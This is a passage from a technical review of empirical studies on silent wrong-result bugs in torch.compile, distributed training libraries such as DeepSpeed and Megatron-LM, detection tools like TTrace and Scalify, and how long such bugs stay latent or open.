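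In the five caching bugs, the graphs were correct when torch.compile created them. Compilation is slow, so torch.compile stores each graph and reuses it as long as its guards still pass. In Li and colleagues' example, a model contains the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a counter that starts at −1. Each call adds one to the counter and returns the number at that position, counting from zero.

| Call | Counter | Correct output | Compiled output |
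|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The guards did not track the changing counter, so PyTorch kept using an outdated graph. This explains the repeated fives, but not why the first four calls were correct. A test would have to call the compiled model at least five times to reveal the bug, and Li and colleagues point out that most existing compiler fuzzers don't make repeated calls.

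Stricter guards can slow a program down. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar model, with a counter that goes up by one on each call, in which TorchDynamo did guard the counter's exact value. The guard kept failing, so PyTorch kept recompiling, which made the program much slower. In their sample, 7 bugs came from missing or incomplete guards and 11 from guards that were too specific. Developers have to decide for every piece of program state whether a change should trigger recompilation, and leaving out a necessary guard can corrupt results.

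Other frameworks that keep compiled code between calls can have the same problem. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) searched the issue trackers of PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore for terms such as "stale", "guard" and "second call". It found 135 candidate reports before excluding help requests, plain crashes and failures that did not depend on an earlier call.

### Operator bugs

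PyTorch offers many high-level operators that torch.compile rewrites as combinations of simpler ones. In 13 of the 21 bugs at this step, the rewritten version did not compute exactly the same result as the original. For instance, the operator diag_embed places values along the diagonal of a larger tensor, and users can specify a dimension with a negative number, which counts from the end. The rewritten version mishandled negative numbers. The MXNet bug in Chen and colleagues' sample also involved a negative index.

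More than half of these bugs (11) needed only one operator with an unusual setting or input, while 9 needed a particular sequence of operators. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, a 2026 paper on automatic testing, gives an example of the second kind. The model applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, then adds up the probabilities and rounds the total down to a whole number. Probabilities sum to 1, so torch.compile replaced the addition with the constant 1.0.

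In float32, however, the computed sum can be 0.99999994, the largest representable number below 1. Eager execution would then round down to 0, whereas the compiled model returns 1. The compiled result is arguably better, since it matches exact arithmetic. The shortcut is harder to defend if the input contains a NaN, the special value that marks an undefined result. The sum should then also be NaN, which would let the user see the problem, but the compiled model would use a constant 1.0 instead.

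The 23 code-generation bugs occur one step later, when torch.compile turns operators into C++ or Triton code. In 13 of them, the generated code used a numerically unstable method or rounded at a different precision from eager PyTorch. One of the sensitive operators that Li and colleagues mention is acosh, the inverse hyperbolic cosine. The textbook formula is

acosh(x) = ln(x + √(x² − 1))

For x = 10²⁰ the answer is about 46.7. But float32 can't hold numbers above roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, so x² overflows to infinity, and a program that evaluates the formula as written returns infinity.

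Another bug affected polygamma, a family of functions numbered from zero. PyTorch has a dedicated routine for function 1, but the C++ code generated by torch.compile had a special case only for function 0 and used a less accurate general method for the rest. This made the rounding error larger, but a test with a wide tolerance could easily have missed it. A single operator was enough to trigger each of the 23 bugs. In principle, this makes them easy to test for, but the test also has to use an extreme value or a boundary case.

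### Memory bugs and the lost in-place change

In-place operations, which overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one, caused more of the 116 bugs than any other subcategory. They are hard to compile correctly because two tensors can be aliases, which share storage.

One bug that Li and colleagues describe involves unfold, an operation that views a tensor as a series of overlapping windows. Take x = [−1, −2, −3] and windows of length two:

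y = [[−1, −2], [−2, −3]]

Although y appears to hold four numbers, it is stored as only three, the same three that make up x. If the program overwrites the values in y with their absolute values, x should change too.

| | y | x | Sum of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager execution | [[1, 2], [2, 3]] | [1, 2, 3] | 6 |
| Compiled, with the bug | [[1, 2], [2, 3]] | [−1, −2, −3] | −6 |

Compilers usually handle such code by functionalization, which replaces "overwrite y" with "compute a new tensor from y". This form is easier to optimise, but the compiler later has to copy the new values back to wherever the program will read them. If it fails to detect that x and y share storage, x keeps its old values, and a test that compared only y would still pass.

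Faulty alias tracking of this sort caused 17 of the 25 bugs. In another example, the alias came from expand, which repeats a tensor without copying it, and the compiled model made the wrong changes to every element except the first. The other 8 came from mistakes in the optimisations themselves, such as deleting an operation that was still needed. The bugs typically appeared when a program applied an in-place operation to an alias, and in-place operations by themselves were usually harmless.

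The 14 layout bugs concern the order of numbers in memory. A table is stored as a single sequence, either row by row or column by column, and code that assumes the wrong order reads the wrong values. In one case, the operator argwhere produced a table of positions, with one row per match, and stored it column by column. For example, it would store matches at (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1) as 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. The second column is the last three numbers, 2, 0, 1, but the generated code started reading at the second number and would have returned 1, 2, 2. That result has the right number of values, and all of them are plausible positions.

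The remaining ten bugs fall outside the six subcategories. Three involved numerical precision, two came from the external Triton compiler, and five were configuration problems. One of the five was a C++ compiler setting that allows "unsafe" mathematical shortcuts. Eager PyTorch does not use that setting, which changes rounding, so whether it counts as a bug depends partly on how large a numerical difference is tolerated.

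Existing fuzzers do not yet cover this variety of bugs. Five of them together detected only 26 of the 77 bugs that Li and colleagues could use as a benchmark.

### TorchDynamo on its own

Yuan and colleagues studied only the capture stage. They collected closed issues from 30 June 2024 to 30 June 2025 that had PyTorch's TorchDynamo label and at least one linked fix, and ended up with 123 bugs. GPT-5 summarised each report and assigned a symptom, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. There were 88 crashes (71.5%), 28 inconsistencies (22.8%) and 7 timeouts (5.7%).

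An inconsistency here is roughly a wrong-result bug. The match may not be exact, because it is unclear which of the three symptoms covers unexpected graph breaks. Several of the paper's examples involve these breaks, which slow a program down without changing its output.

By task, symbolic execution of bytecode accounted for 57 bugs, graph breaks for 24, side effects for 23 and guards for 19. The most frequent trouble spot was user-defined classes, with 32 bugs. Python lets programmers redefine almost any behaviour of a class, including when two objects count as equal. In one report, a user had defined equality for a class, but the compiled program ignored that definition when evaluating "not equal" and returned incorrect outputs.

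In another bug, TorchDynamo read an outdated entry from a list that grew while the program was reading from it. The list began with two copies of the input, and each of two modules was supposed to process the latest entry and append its result. If the input is 1 and each module doubles what it receives, the list should end up as 1, 1, 2, 4. With the bug, the second module would double the original 1 instead of the first module's output, giving 1, 1, 2, 2.

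Fixing a reported bug did not always remove its cause. The fix for the equality bug, for example, covered only that combination of operators. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5 write 170 new tests based on the known causes and ran them on PyTorch 2.10, they found 23 more bugs. Developers have confirmed 15 of these and labelled two as silent correctness bugs. Seven of the 23 again involved operators that the user had redefined. A closed issue is therefore weak evidence that similar cases work.

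### Why the shares differ

| Study | Sample | Wrong-output bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Ma and colleagues, as cited by Li and colleagues | TVM, Glow and nGraph, before torch.compile | 151 of 575 | 26.3% |
| Li and colleagues | torch.compile, high-priority issues | 57 of 138 | 41.3% |
| Li and colleagues | torch.compile, closed bug reports of any priority | 253 of 1,582 | 16.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | TorchDynamo, fixed bugs | 28 of 123 | 22.8% |

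The 41.3% seems to depend mostly on the high-priority label, since wrong-result bugs make up just 16.0% of torch.compile reports of any priority. Li and colleagues compare the 41.3% with the 26.3% for older compilers and take the gap as a sign that wrong-result bugs are a particularly critical problem in torch.compile. However, the 41.3% covers only the most urgent reports for one compiler, while the 26.3% covers bugs of all kinds in three others. Developers probably treat a wrong result as more urgent than a typical crash, because users can't see it. The 41.3% is therefore much better evidence of how serious these bugs are than of how common they are.

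However, the 16.0% is probably too low because its denominator includes reports that developers never confirmed. *False-Positive Bug Reports in Deep Learning Compilers*, a study of 1,075 closed issues and discussions for TVM and Intel's OpenVINO, found that many reports come from misunderstandings or incorrect configuration. In Chen and colleagues' framework data, misconfigurations seldom led to incorrect functionality. Removing false reports would therefore tend to remove more apparent crashes than wrong results, which would raise the share of wrong results.

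Yuan and colleagues' sample contains only fixed bugs, which avoids much of this problem, but it covers only one component, TorchDynamo. If TorchDynamo misreads a Python object, the program often stops with an error. The unstable arithmetic behind many of the silent operator bugs arises later, in TorchInductor. A study of the whole compiler with the same selection rules would probably find a larger share of wrong results than 22.8%, but nobody has done that comparison.

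The period matters mainly for the 2021 study, whose bugs predate torch.compile and come from compilers that did not capture running programs. Its 26.3% is only 3.5 points above the TorchDynamo figure, and with 123 bugs in the smaller sample, chance could produce that difference. The two PyTorch studies overlap by almost ten months, so some bugs may appear in both and their counts can't be added together.

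## Studies of distributed training libraries

A compiled model can be checked against eager execution, but a large distributed run often has no reference to check against, because the whole model doesn't fit on one GPU. Distributed training also has a different kind of bug, in which every GPU does its own arithmetic correctly but the library combines the results wrongly or not at all.

### What has to match across GPUs

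In data parallelism, each GPU trains a full copy of the model on its share of the batch, and the copies must stay identical. BLOOM's copies diverged. The loss is normally a mean over the batch, so when the shares are equal, the correct gradient is the mean of the GPUs' gradients. The library computes this mean by summing the gradients with an all-reduce and dividing by the number of GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits a single operator across GPUs. For example, a layer might multiply the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 by the weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and add up the products to get 70. If one GPU holds the first two weights and another holds the last two, they compute 17 and 53, and an all-reduce adds these to get 70. Dividing the sum by two, as in data parallelism, would give 35, which is wrong, but the tensor would still have the right shape.

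Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs and sends small pieces of each batch through them in turn. Most weights then exist on only one GPU. The main exception is the table of word embeddings, which many language models use both at the input and at the output. The first and last GPUs each keep a copy, so the library has to add the gradients from both copies and give them the same update.

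Context parallelism splits a long text across GPUs, so each holds only some of the tokens (words or pieces of words). The GPUs have to exchange data when a token's result depends on tokens held by another GPU, and the loss has to be a mean over all the tokens. If one GPU has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 300 with a mean loss of 4, the correct loss is 3.5, but averaging the two means gives 3. The Keras loss bug was the same mistake, but a library that also calculates the gradients from the wrong average will train on the wrong objective.

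Libraries often combine these methods with ZeRO, which saves memory by splitting the optimiser's stored data, and optionally the gradients and weights, among GPUs that would otherwise each hold a full copy. The library then has to collect the updated pieces from every GPU before the next step.

### Two gradients added but not halved

Suppose two GPUs calculate gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 for the same weight. The mean is 0.4, but a faulty library adds the gradients without dividing by two, so the optimiser receives 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent then lowers the weight by 0.08 instead of 0.04. Every step is twice as long as intended, as if the user had doubled the learning rate. With 64 GPUs, the steps would be 64 times too long, and training would probably fail visibly.

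Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, behaves differently. Its step is

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Doubling every gradient doubles m and quadruples v, so √v doubles too and the factor cancels. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for averages that start at zero, the correct run has 0.4/√0.16 = 1 and the faulty run has 0.8/√0.64 = 1. Only gradients about as small as ε make a noticeable difference. The loss curves of the two runs can therefore look the same, even with 64 GPUs.

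The error cancels out only while it stays constant. If the job restarts on four GPUs instead of two, the gradient sum doubles again. At Adam's usual settings, m adjusts within a few dozen steps but v needs a few thousand, so for a while the updates can be nearly twice as large as they should be.

Gradient clipping causes a more lasting problem. To protect a run from occasional extreme batches, the library measures the length (norm) of the whole gradient and shortens it if it exceeds a limit, for example 1. With doubled gradients, that limit is really 0.5:

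| Batch | True norm | Correct norm after clipping | Doubled norm | Doubled norm after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The second batch is ordinary and should have twice the influence of the first, but in the faulty run it has only 1.25 times as much. With 64 GPUs, the effective limit is about 0.016, and clipping would cut all three gradients to the same length. Adam does not undo the shortening, because it varies from batch to batch. The run may still produce a usable model, and only a second, correct run would show how much worse the bug made it. The logged gradient norm is twice its true value throughout, but an engineer would not notice without knowing the true value.

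### Bug records for DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI

In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 308 closed issues that had the label "bug" and a merged fix. Of these, 168 came from Microsoft's DeepSpeed, 131 from HPC-AI Tech's Colossal-AI, and only 9 from Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

The three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and build failures. Incorrect functionality here means that a program runs normally but gives wrong output. In one such case, a Colossal-AI data loader kept supplying the same prompts. In another, DeepSpeed updated the learning rate only after the optimiser had taken its step, so the optimiser was still using the default rate. A third bug made DeepSpeed give different outputs for identical inputs and a fixed random seed, and the fix changed 1,155 lines of code.

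The most frequent causes were API misuse (calling a function in the wrong way), configuration errors, incorrect implementation and missing checks on preconditions. Four further causes arise from the distributed design:

- allocation strategy errors, such as creating a tensor on the wrong device
- distributed communication errors
- distributed tensor errors, for instance wrong assumptions about a tensor's memory layout after a transfer
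- concurrency errors, where one process changes data that another still needs

Almost every cause could lead to any of the main symptoms. In a Colossal-AI concurrency error, for example, a process that had finished exchanging gradients cleared a store that other processes might still be reading. Depending on the timing, this caused a crash or a wrong number. The error is a typical Mandelbug in Du and colleagues' terms.

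Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, studied the same three libraries but selected issues in almost the opposite way. They first excluded every issue with a linked pull request, then those resolved by changing the library's own code. The first step left 1,569 closed bug issues, of which they kept 849: 496 for DeepSpeed, 305 for Colossal-AI and 48 for Megatron-LM. Most of these concern failed installations, wrong settings and misuse. The sample would not include a silent bug that the developers found and fixed in the library.

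The study's headline figure is that 45.1% of symptoms occur only in distributed frameworks. This must be a share of issues, since no whole number of its 34 symptom types comes to 45.1%. The percentages for the five stages of work lead to the same total:

| Stage | Issues | Specific to distributed use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and importing | 210 | about 4 | 2% |
| Setting up communication | 79 | 75 | 95% |
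| Preparing data and model | 51 | 20 | 39% |
| Training and evaluation | 423 | 246 | 58% |
| Inference | 86 | 38 | 44% |
| All | 849 | 383 | 45.1% |

Without the installation problems, the share specific to distributed use rises to 59%.

Wrong results are harder to count. Among the 86 inference issues, about ten involved inconsistent outputs and three involved other functional errors. For training, the nearest category is "unexpected performance", with about 93 issues, but it combines slow runs with unstable gradients and malformed tensors. If these categories contain all the wrong results, they make up between 1.5% (13 issues) and 12.5% (106 issues) of the sample. Even the upper figure is lower than in most of the framework and compiler studies, as expected given that the sample excludes bugs in the library's own code. User error also caused some of the wrong outputs. In one DeepSpeed case,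 a user misapplied a function that divides inputs among processes, so the GPUs received different inputs and returned mismatched outputs.

In a third study, *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (2025), Gao, Lu and colleagues analysed 300 issue reports and their fixes from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. API misuse (19.67%) and configuration errors (18.33%) were again the most common causes. The researchers also concluded that current testing and debugging are often insufficient for parallel training and large-scale numerical computation, where silent bugs like the one in the two-GPU example arise.

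### How TTrace compares a distributed run with a reference

TTrace gets around the missing oracle by using a version of the model small enough for one GPU. Jiang and colleagues assume that the single-GPU program is correct, or at least much less likely to contain a mistake, and look for the first place where the distributed program departs from it. The procedure has five steps:

1. TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, about as large as a rounding error. The differences between the two runs show how much rounding error to expect in each tensor and set the thresholds.
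2. The user writes short annotations that describe how the distributed program splits each tensor.
3. TTrace runs both programs for one training step with the same starting weights and data. It records the inputs and outputs of each module (a layer or part of one), the gradients, and the weights after the update.
4. It reassembles the split tensors and compares them with the reference. If GPUs that should hold identical copies disagree, it reports that too.
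5. To locate a bug, it replaces the inputs of every module with the same tensors in both programs. An error in an early layer can then no longer spread, and only the faulty module still gives a different result.

The comparison uses the relative error

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the reference tensor, B is the distributed one, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. If B is twice A, as in the two-GPU example, the relative error is 100%, far above any plausible rounding error. Adam's cancellation does not hide the bug, because TTrace records the gradients before the optimiser uses them.

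Perturbing the input works only if the network does not amplify small errors too much. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected error in the forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For gradients, the bound contains a constant C raised to the number of layers the gradient has passed through. Over 126 layers, that factor is 3.5 if C is 1.01, but about 160,000 if C is 1.1. The method therefore depends on C being very close to 1. The measurements support this assumption for networks of up to 128 layers, where the gradient errors stayed near the basic rounding error of bfloat16.

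TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that Jiang and colleagues reproduced from the issue pages of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, Nvidia's library for low-precision training. Yu and colleagues' sample contains only nine Megatron-LM bugs of any kind, which suggests that requiring a "bug" label and a linked fix can exclude many bugs. TTrace took 54 seconds to identify the word-embedding bug that had taken hours to show in the loss curve. Jiang and colleagues then tried many combinations of parallelism on the latest stable releases and found three more silent bugs. Nvidia confirmed all three and had fixed two when the paper appeared.

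Eight of the 14 bugs are wrong computations. One involves activation recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate tensors and recalculating them for the backward pass. The library used an outdated input for the recalculation, so the gradients were wrong. Two others resemble the two-GPU example. Megatron-LM scaled the loss by the wrong factor, once under data parallelism and once under context parallelism. An error in the scale of the loss changes the scale of every gradient computed from it by the same factor.

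Four bugs involve wrong communication, in which GPUs exchange data in the wrong order, in the wrong groups or at the wrong time. In one, ZeRO broke the tie between the input and output word embeddings, so instead of one shared table the model had two that received different updates.

The remaining two are missing communications between GPUs. One of the new bugs affected layer normalisation, an operator that rescales the numbers in each layer and has a few trainable weights. Sequence parallelism divides the tokens among GPUs for this kind of operator, so each GPU has a copy of these weights but processes only some of the tokens. The GPUs then have to add up their gradients for these weights, but the library skipped this step.

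For eight of the 14 bugs, including all three new ones, the only listed impact is wrong gradients. Two more affected the weight update. A test that ran the model forward once and compared the outputs would therefore have missed these ten bugs.

The perfect score on known bugs is weak evidence of the detection rate for unknown ones, because the set included only bugs that were already recognised and could be reproduced. TTrace will miss bugs that take more than one training step to appear, such as a fault in reloading a saved run, and bugs that affect only models too large for a single GPU. It will also miss any mistake that both programs share, such as a wrong gradient formula in an operator. The three new bugs are stronger evidence, because they were in released versions of widely used libraries and existing tests had not caught them.

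### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

Another way to deal with rounding is to compare programs' computational graphs instead of numerical values. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool called Scalify. The tool uses rules about which operations are equivalent to check whether the graphs of a single-device and a distributed program end in the same result.

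In the tensor-parallel example, a rule would state that the two partial products add up to the full one. With the all-reduce in place, both graphs produce 70. Without it, the distributed graph still has two separate partial sums, and Scalify reports the first operation that uses them. Scalify never calculates the values, so its running time doesn't depend on the size of the tensors. It checked Llama-3.1-405B, a 405-billion-parameter language model, in under three minutes on a six-core processor. TTrace would need a smaller version of that model.

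Zulkifli and colleagues recreated 19 silent bugs from various libraries, and Scalify detected 17. Four were missing all-reduces and four were redundant ones. A redundant all-reduce can be as damaging as a missing one, because if 32 devices already hold the complete sum, adding their copies together makes it 32 times too large. The two undetected bugs arose outside graph compilation.

The tests used only inference graphs, although some of the original bugs were in training, including one in a backward pass. For the training bugs, Scalify detected a recreation of the fault in an inference graph. The paper also claims that a successful check rules out software bugs. This is too strong because, according to the paper's own limitations section, the graph can be correct while the program that executes it has a timing error. The check would also miss a faulty kernel, whereas TTrace compares the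 numbers that the kernels produced.

At least two of the recreated bugs, a mixture-of-experts routing error in Megatron-LM and a scaling error in TransformerEngine, are also in TTrace's set, so the two detection counts can't be added. Scalify also found five new bugs, all in Amazon's own libraries. Zulkifli and colleagues have reported these to the developers, but there is no confirmation of them, as there is for TTrace's three.

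## How long silent bugs last

The three new bugs that TTrace found may have been affecting users' training runs for some time. How much work a silent bug can affect depends on three periods:

- **Latent time** runs from the commit (a recorded change to the source code) that introduces the bug to the first report.
- **Open time** runs from the first report to the fix.
- **Exposure time** runs from the fix to the day a particular user installs a version that contains it.

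Suppose a bug enters a framework on 1 March and a user first reports it on 1 September. The developers fix it on 1 November, and a research group installs the fixed version the following May. The latent time is six months, the open time is two months, and the group's exposure time after the fix is another six months. The group could have been getting wrong results for 14 months, but the issue tracker shows only the two months the bug was open. Most studies measure only open time, because GitHub records when each issue opens and closes.

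### From report to fix

Tambon and colleagues timed each of their 77 silent Keras bugs from when the user opened the issue until the issue closed or the user or a developer confirmed a fix. They accepted a confirmed fix as an end point because discussion can continue long afterward. In one case, the user considered the problem solved in June 2020, but the issue didn't close until August.

The paper gives a median of 60 days, probably for all 77 bugs, although the figure appears in a passage about the four performance bugs and could refer only to those. One of the four took over a year, longer than any other bug in the collection.

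Categories with a higher impact tended to have shorter fix times. Tambon and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items. Seven categories make 21 pairs, so without ties

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 21

The correlation coefficient between a category's impact and its median fix time was −0.82 using the researchers' own impact levels and −0.62 using the ratings of the 103 TensorFlow users they surveyed. A coefficient of −0.62 means that the higher-impact category had the shorter median fix time in 17 of the 21 pairs of categories.

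The paper's method section describes these coefficients as comparing fix time with impact, but a sentence in the results describes them as comparing fix time with how common each category is. The second description can't be right. The two slowest categories to fix were wrong displayed messages, which were the third most common category, and wrong shapes, which were more common than performance or structure bugs. Given the order of fix times the paper describes, τ between fix time and frequency could not be stronger than about −0.52.

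If fix time were unrelated to impact, about 7% of random orderings would still give a τ at least as far from zero as −0.62, and about 1% would give one at least as far from zero as −0.82. The link is therefore probably real, but it is based on seven medians, two of which come from only three or four bugs. Tambon and colleagues attribute the link to developers prioritizing serious bugs.

### Open time by type of bug

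Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied torch.compile, measured how long bugs stayed open in a much larger sample in *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks*. They sorted 1,497 closed bugs with merged fixes into 12 types. None of the types is specifically for silent bugs, but algorithm design bugs include wrong loss values, faulty gradients and models that lose accuracy. Data bugs include errors in tensor calculations, and deployment bugs include models that behave abnormally after being saved or exported.

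| Type | MXNet | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm design | 23 days (21 bugs) | 75 days (119) | 130 days (34) |
| Data | 55 days (45) | 40 days (155) | 68 days (96) |
| Deployment | 78 days (7) | 82 days (106) | 67 days (25) |
| Processor | 21 days (10) | 30 days (132) | 99 days (13) |
| Build | 40 days (32) | 31 days (112) | 34 days (31) |
| All 12 types | 47 days (189) | 51 days (926) | 69 days (382) |

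The figures are mean open times, and the last row is the average over all types, weighted by the number of bugs. Algorithm design bugs stayed open about one and a half times as long as the average bug in PyTorch and nearly twice as long in TensorFlow. These results can't be compared directly with the Keras result, where wrong calculations were among the quickest to be fixed, because the types here describe where the fault lies and mix silent bugs with crashes.

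Some of the averages are also medians and others are means, and one long-lived bug can raise a mean far above the median. For example, five bugs that stay open for 5, 10, 20, 30 and 300 days have a median of 20 days and a mean of 73. Among TensorFlow's 34 algorithm design bugs, a single bug that stayed open for two years would account for about 21 days of the mean.

In PyTorch, bugs that needed fixes in more than one programming language, such as Python and the C++ underneath, stayed open significantly longer than others, but there was no significant difference in MXNet or TensorFlow. Needing such a fix also can't explain much of the variation between bug types. More than half of PyTorch's data bugs needed one, compared with 31% of all its bugs, yet data bugs closed sooner than average.

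For distributed training libraries, Yu and colleagues report that about 6% of their 308 bugs stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. The share open for over a month is at least that high, since the figure excludes bugs with ten or fewer comments. In one of these cases, DeepSpeed's logs contained warnings about a feature that the user had turned off. The user suspected the warnings, but DeepSpeed was actually sending numbers in one 16-bit format as if they were in another, which produced infinite gradients. Without the warnings, the bug might have taken even longer to find.

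Repair times vary widely. The DeepSpeed bug that gave different outputs for identical inputs took about two weeks to fix. A Colossal-AI bug that crashed pipeline training took three and a half months, and adding support for in-place operations to Colossal-AI's tensor type took nearly five. Bugs can also be hard to fix because they are hard to reproduce. One DeepSpeed error occurred only with a large model on eight high-end GPUs, and a second user with less hardware couldn't trigger it.

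### Before the first report

There are two main ways to measure latent time. The first is to search the project's history for the commit that last changed the lines a fix replaced. This can point to the wrong commit, for example if someone later reformatted those lines, and it doesn't work directly when the fix only adds a missing check. The second is to take code that triggers the bug and run it on older versions until one gives the right result. If each test halves the range of suspect commits, ten tests are enough to search about a thousand.

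TensorFlow issue 32420 is a simple example of the second method. It is the report in Tambon and colleagues' collection about slow repeated evaluation calls. The calls pushed memory use up to about 1,500 megabytes in TensorFlow 2.0, but it stayed at 176 megabytes in TensorFlow 1.x, so the bug must have entered somewhere between the two. Tambon and colleagues recommend this kind of search to find the causes of silent bugs. They collected the affected version and code to reproduce the bug where they could, but their paper doesn't report latent times.

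Callaghan and Fischer (2024), in *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs*, applied the second method systematically, though not specifically to silent bugs. They started from BugsInPy, a collection of fixed bugs from 17 Python projects, including Keras. Each entry contains the code just before and just after a fix, with at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Callaghan and Fischer copied these tests into earlier entries. They counted a bug as already present if its test failed there in the same way and they could trace at least one faulty line back to that version unchanged.

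The 45 Keras versions contained an average of 5.2 known bugs each. There is one version for each of the 45 bugs, so the average bug was present in about five versions. Each version had its own tests, nearly 25,000 on average, but these had not led developers to the bugs they fixed later.

Across the projects, the average bug lasted about one to two weeks, but most projects had at least one that lasted more than 100 to 200 days. These figures include both latent and open time, yet the average is well below the 60 days that Tambon and colleagues report for open time alone. Callaghan and Fischer's method probably explains much of the gap. If a copied test won't run on an older version, or if someone has since edited the faulty lines, the bug appears to start later than it did. When no earlier entry shows the bug, its measured life begins at the last commit before the fix, which may be only hours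 earlier. Callaghan and Fischer call their figures a lower estimate.

### Two bugs that outlasted a fix or a closed report

*the bug that taught me more about PyTorch* (Simon, 2025) describes a training run on a MacBook in which half of a two-layer network never changed. Simon spent days adjusting settings because she assumed the mistake was hers. The cause was a bug in PyTorch's support for Apple GPUs. When a tensor had an unusual memory layout, two operations used by the Adam optimiser computed the right numbers but wrote them to a temporary store instead of the tensor. The running average of squared gradients therefore stayed at zero. The final weight update was lost in the same way, so the affected weights kept their starting values.

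PyTorch introduced its Apple GPU support in version 1.12, released in June 2022, and fixed the two operations in version 2.4, released in July 2024. The bug was therefore latent or open in released versions for at most about two years. If the training run took place shortly before Simon published her account in October 2025, the fix had been available for around 15 months.

Upgrading to PyTorch 2.4 did not fully fix the problem. According to Simon, operations that fill a tensor with random numbers still had the same fault in PyTorch 2.10 on versions of macOS before 15. Counting each operation as a separate bug gives two or more lifetimes, the first of which ended in 2024, instead of one longer lifetime for the underlying fault.

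The second case is a bug in how people used PyTorch's DataLoader, which can prepare training data in several parallel processes. Each process inherited the same state of NumPy's random number generator, so they all produced the same "random" numbers. In *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user shows two processes both drawing 68,669, then 230,721. Another thread, *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, adds that the numbers repeated in the next pass through the data. Training images are changed at random to give the model more variety, but here some of the changes were duplicates.

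The first user opened an issue, number 41329, and was told that this was documented behaviour and not a bug. People were still arguing about it in April 2021, when a widely read post called the behaviour a bug that affected thousands of open-source projects. *the quest for prng*, a blog post written in response, argues that it is a feature. The same fault appears to be in Ho and colleagues' sample of fixed PyTorch bugs, which ends in October 2022. A study that treated the closing of issue 41329 as the end of the bug would miss the time from then until the eventual fix. The start of the bug is also hard to date, because the bug came from the way two libraries worked together.

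Exposure time is even harder to study, since issue trackers don't record when users upgrade. Some of the Keras fixes first appeared in a nightly build, an automatic daily version of the unreleased code, so most users would have had to wait for the next official release. Most of the Keras bugs have no precise fix in the code, so it would often be hard to check whether a particular copy of TensorFlow was affected.

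### Why closed issues make bugs look short-lived

The studies of open time above include only closed issues, which distorts their results. Suppose a release on day 0 contains eight wrong-result bugs, and a researcher examines the issue tracker on day 300.

| Bug | First report | Fix | Latent time (days) | Open time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 10 | day 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | day 50 | none yet | 50 | over 250 |
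| C | day 90 | day 140 | 90 | 50 |
| D | day 150 | none yet | 150 | over 150 |
| E | day 200 | day 280 | 200 | 80 |
| F | day 270 | none yet | 270 | over 30 |
| G | none yet | none yet | over 300 | not started |
| H | none yet | none yet | over 300 | not started |

For the closed issues alone (A, C and E), the median latent time is 90 days, the median open time 50 days, and the median total life 140 days. For all eight bugs, the median latent time is 175 days. Developers have fixed only three of the eight by day 300, so the median total life for all eight must be more than 300 days.

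Statisticians can correct for the bugs that are still open with a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It works out the share of bugs still open after each length of time, using only the bugs observed for at least that long. One of the six reported bugs closes 20 days after its report, which leaves 5/6 open. F drops out after 30 days because nobody has observed it for longer. At 50 days, one of the remaining four closes, and at 80 days one of the remaining three:

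5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.42

The share of reports still open first falls below half at 80 days, so the estimated median open time is 80 days, not 50. This correction assumes that recent reports take about as long to resolve as older ones. It does not account for G and H, which are not in the tracker.

None of the published open times above includes this correction, so the 60-day median for Keras is probably too low, as are the means in the larger study by Li and colleagues. That study also dropped any bug that didn't match exactly one pull request. This excluded bugs that needed several attempts to fix, which probably stayed open longer than most.

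Choosing bugs by the date of the fix instead of the report still limits the sample, but in a different way. Chen and colleagues took their fixes from periods of 14 to 40 months, depending on the framework. Such a sample can include a bug that is many years old if someone fixed it during the period, but not one that was still in the code at the end.

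## Testing experiments that compare two implementations

Correcting an issue tracker's figures can't reveal bugs that nobody has reported. To find those, researchers test the software themselves, usually by differential testing. They run the same computation in two implementations and treat a disagreement as a possible bug. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, so a fuzzer (a program that automatically generates many test inputs) can try thousands of models without a person checking each one.

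### From a random model to a confirmed bug

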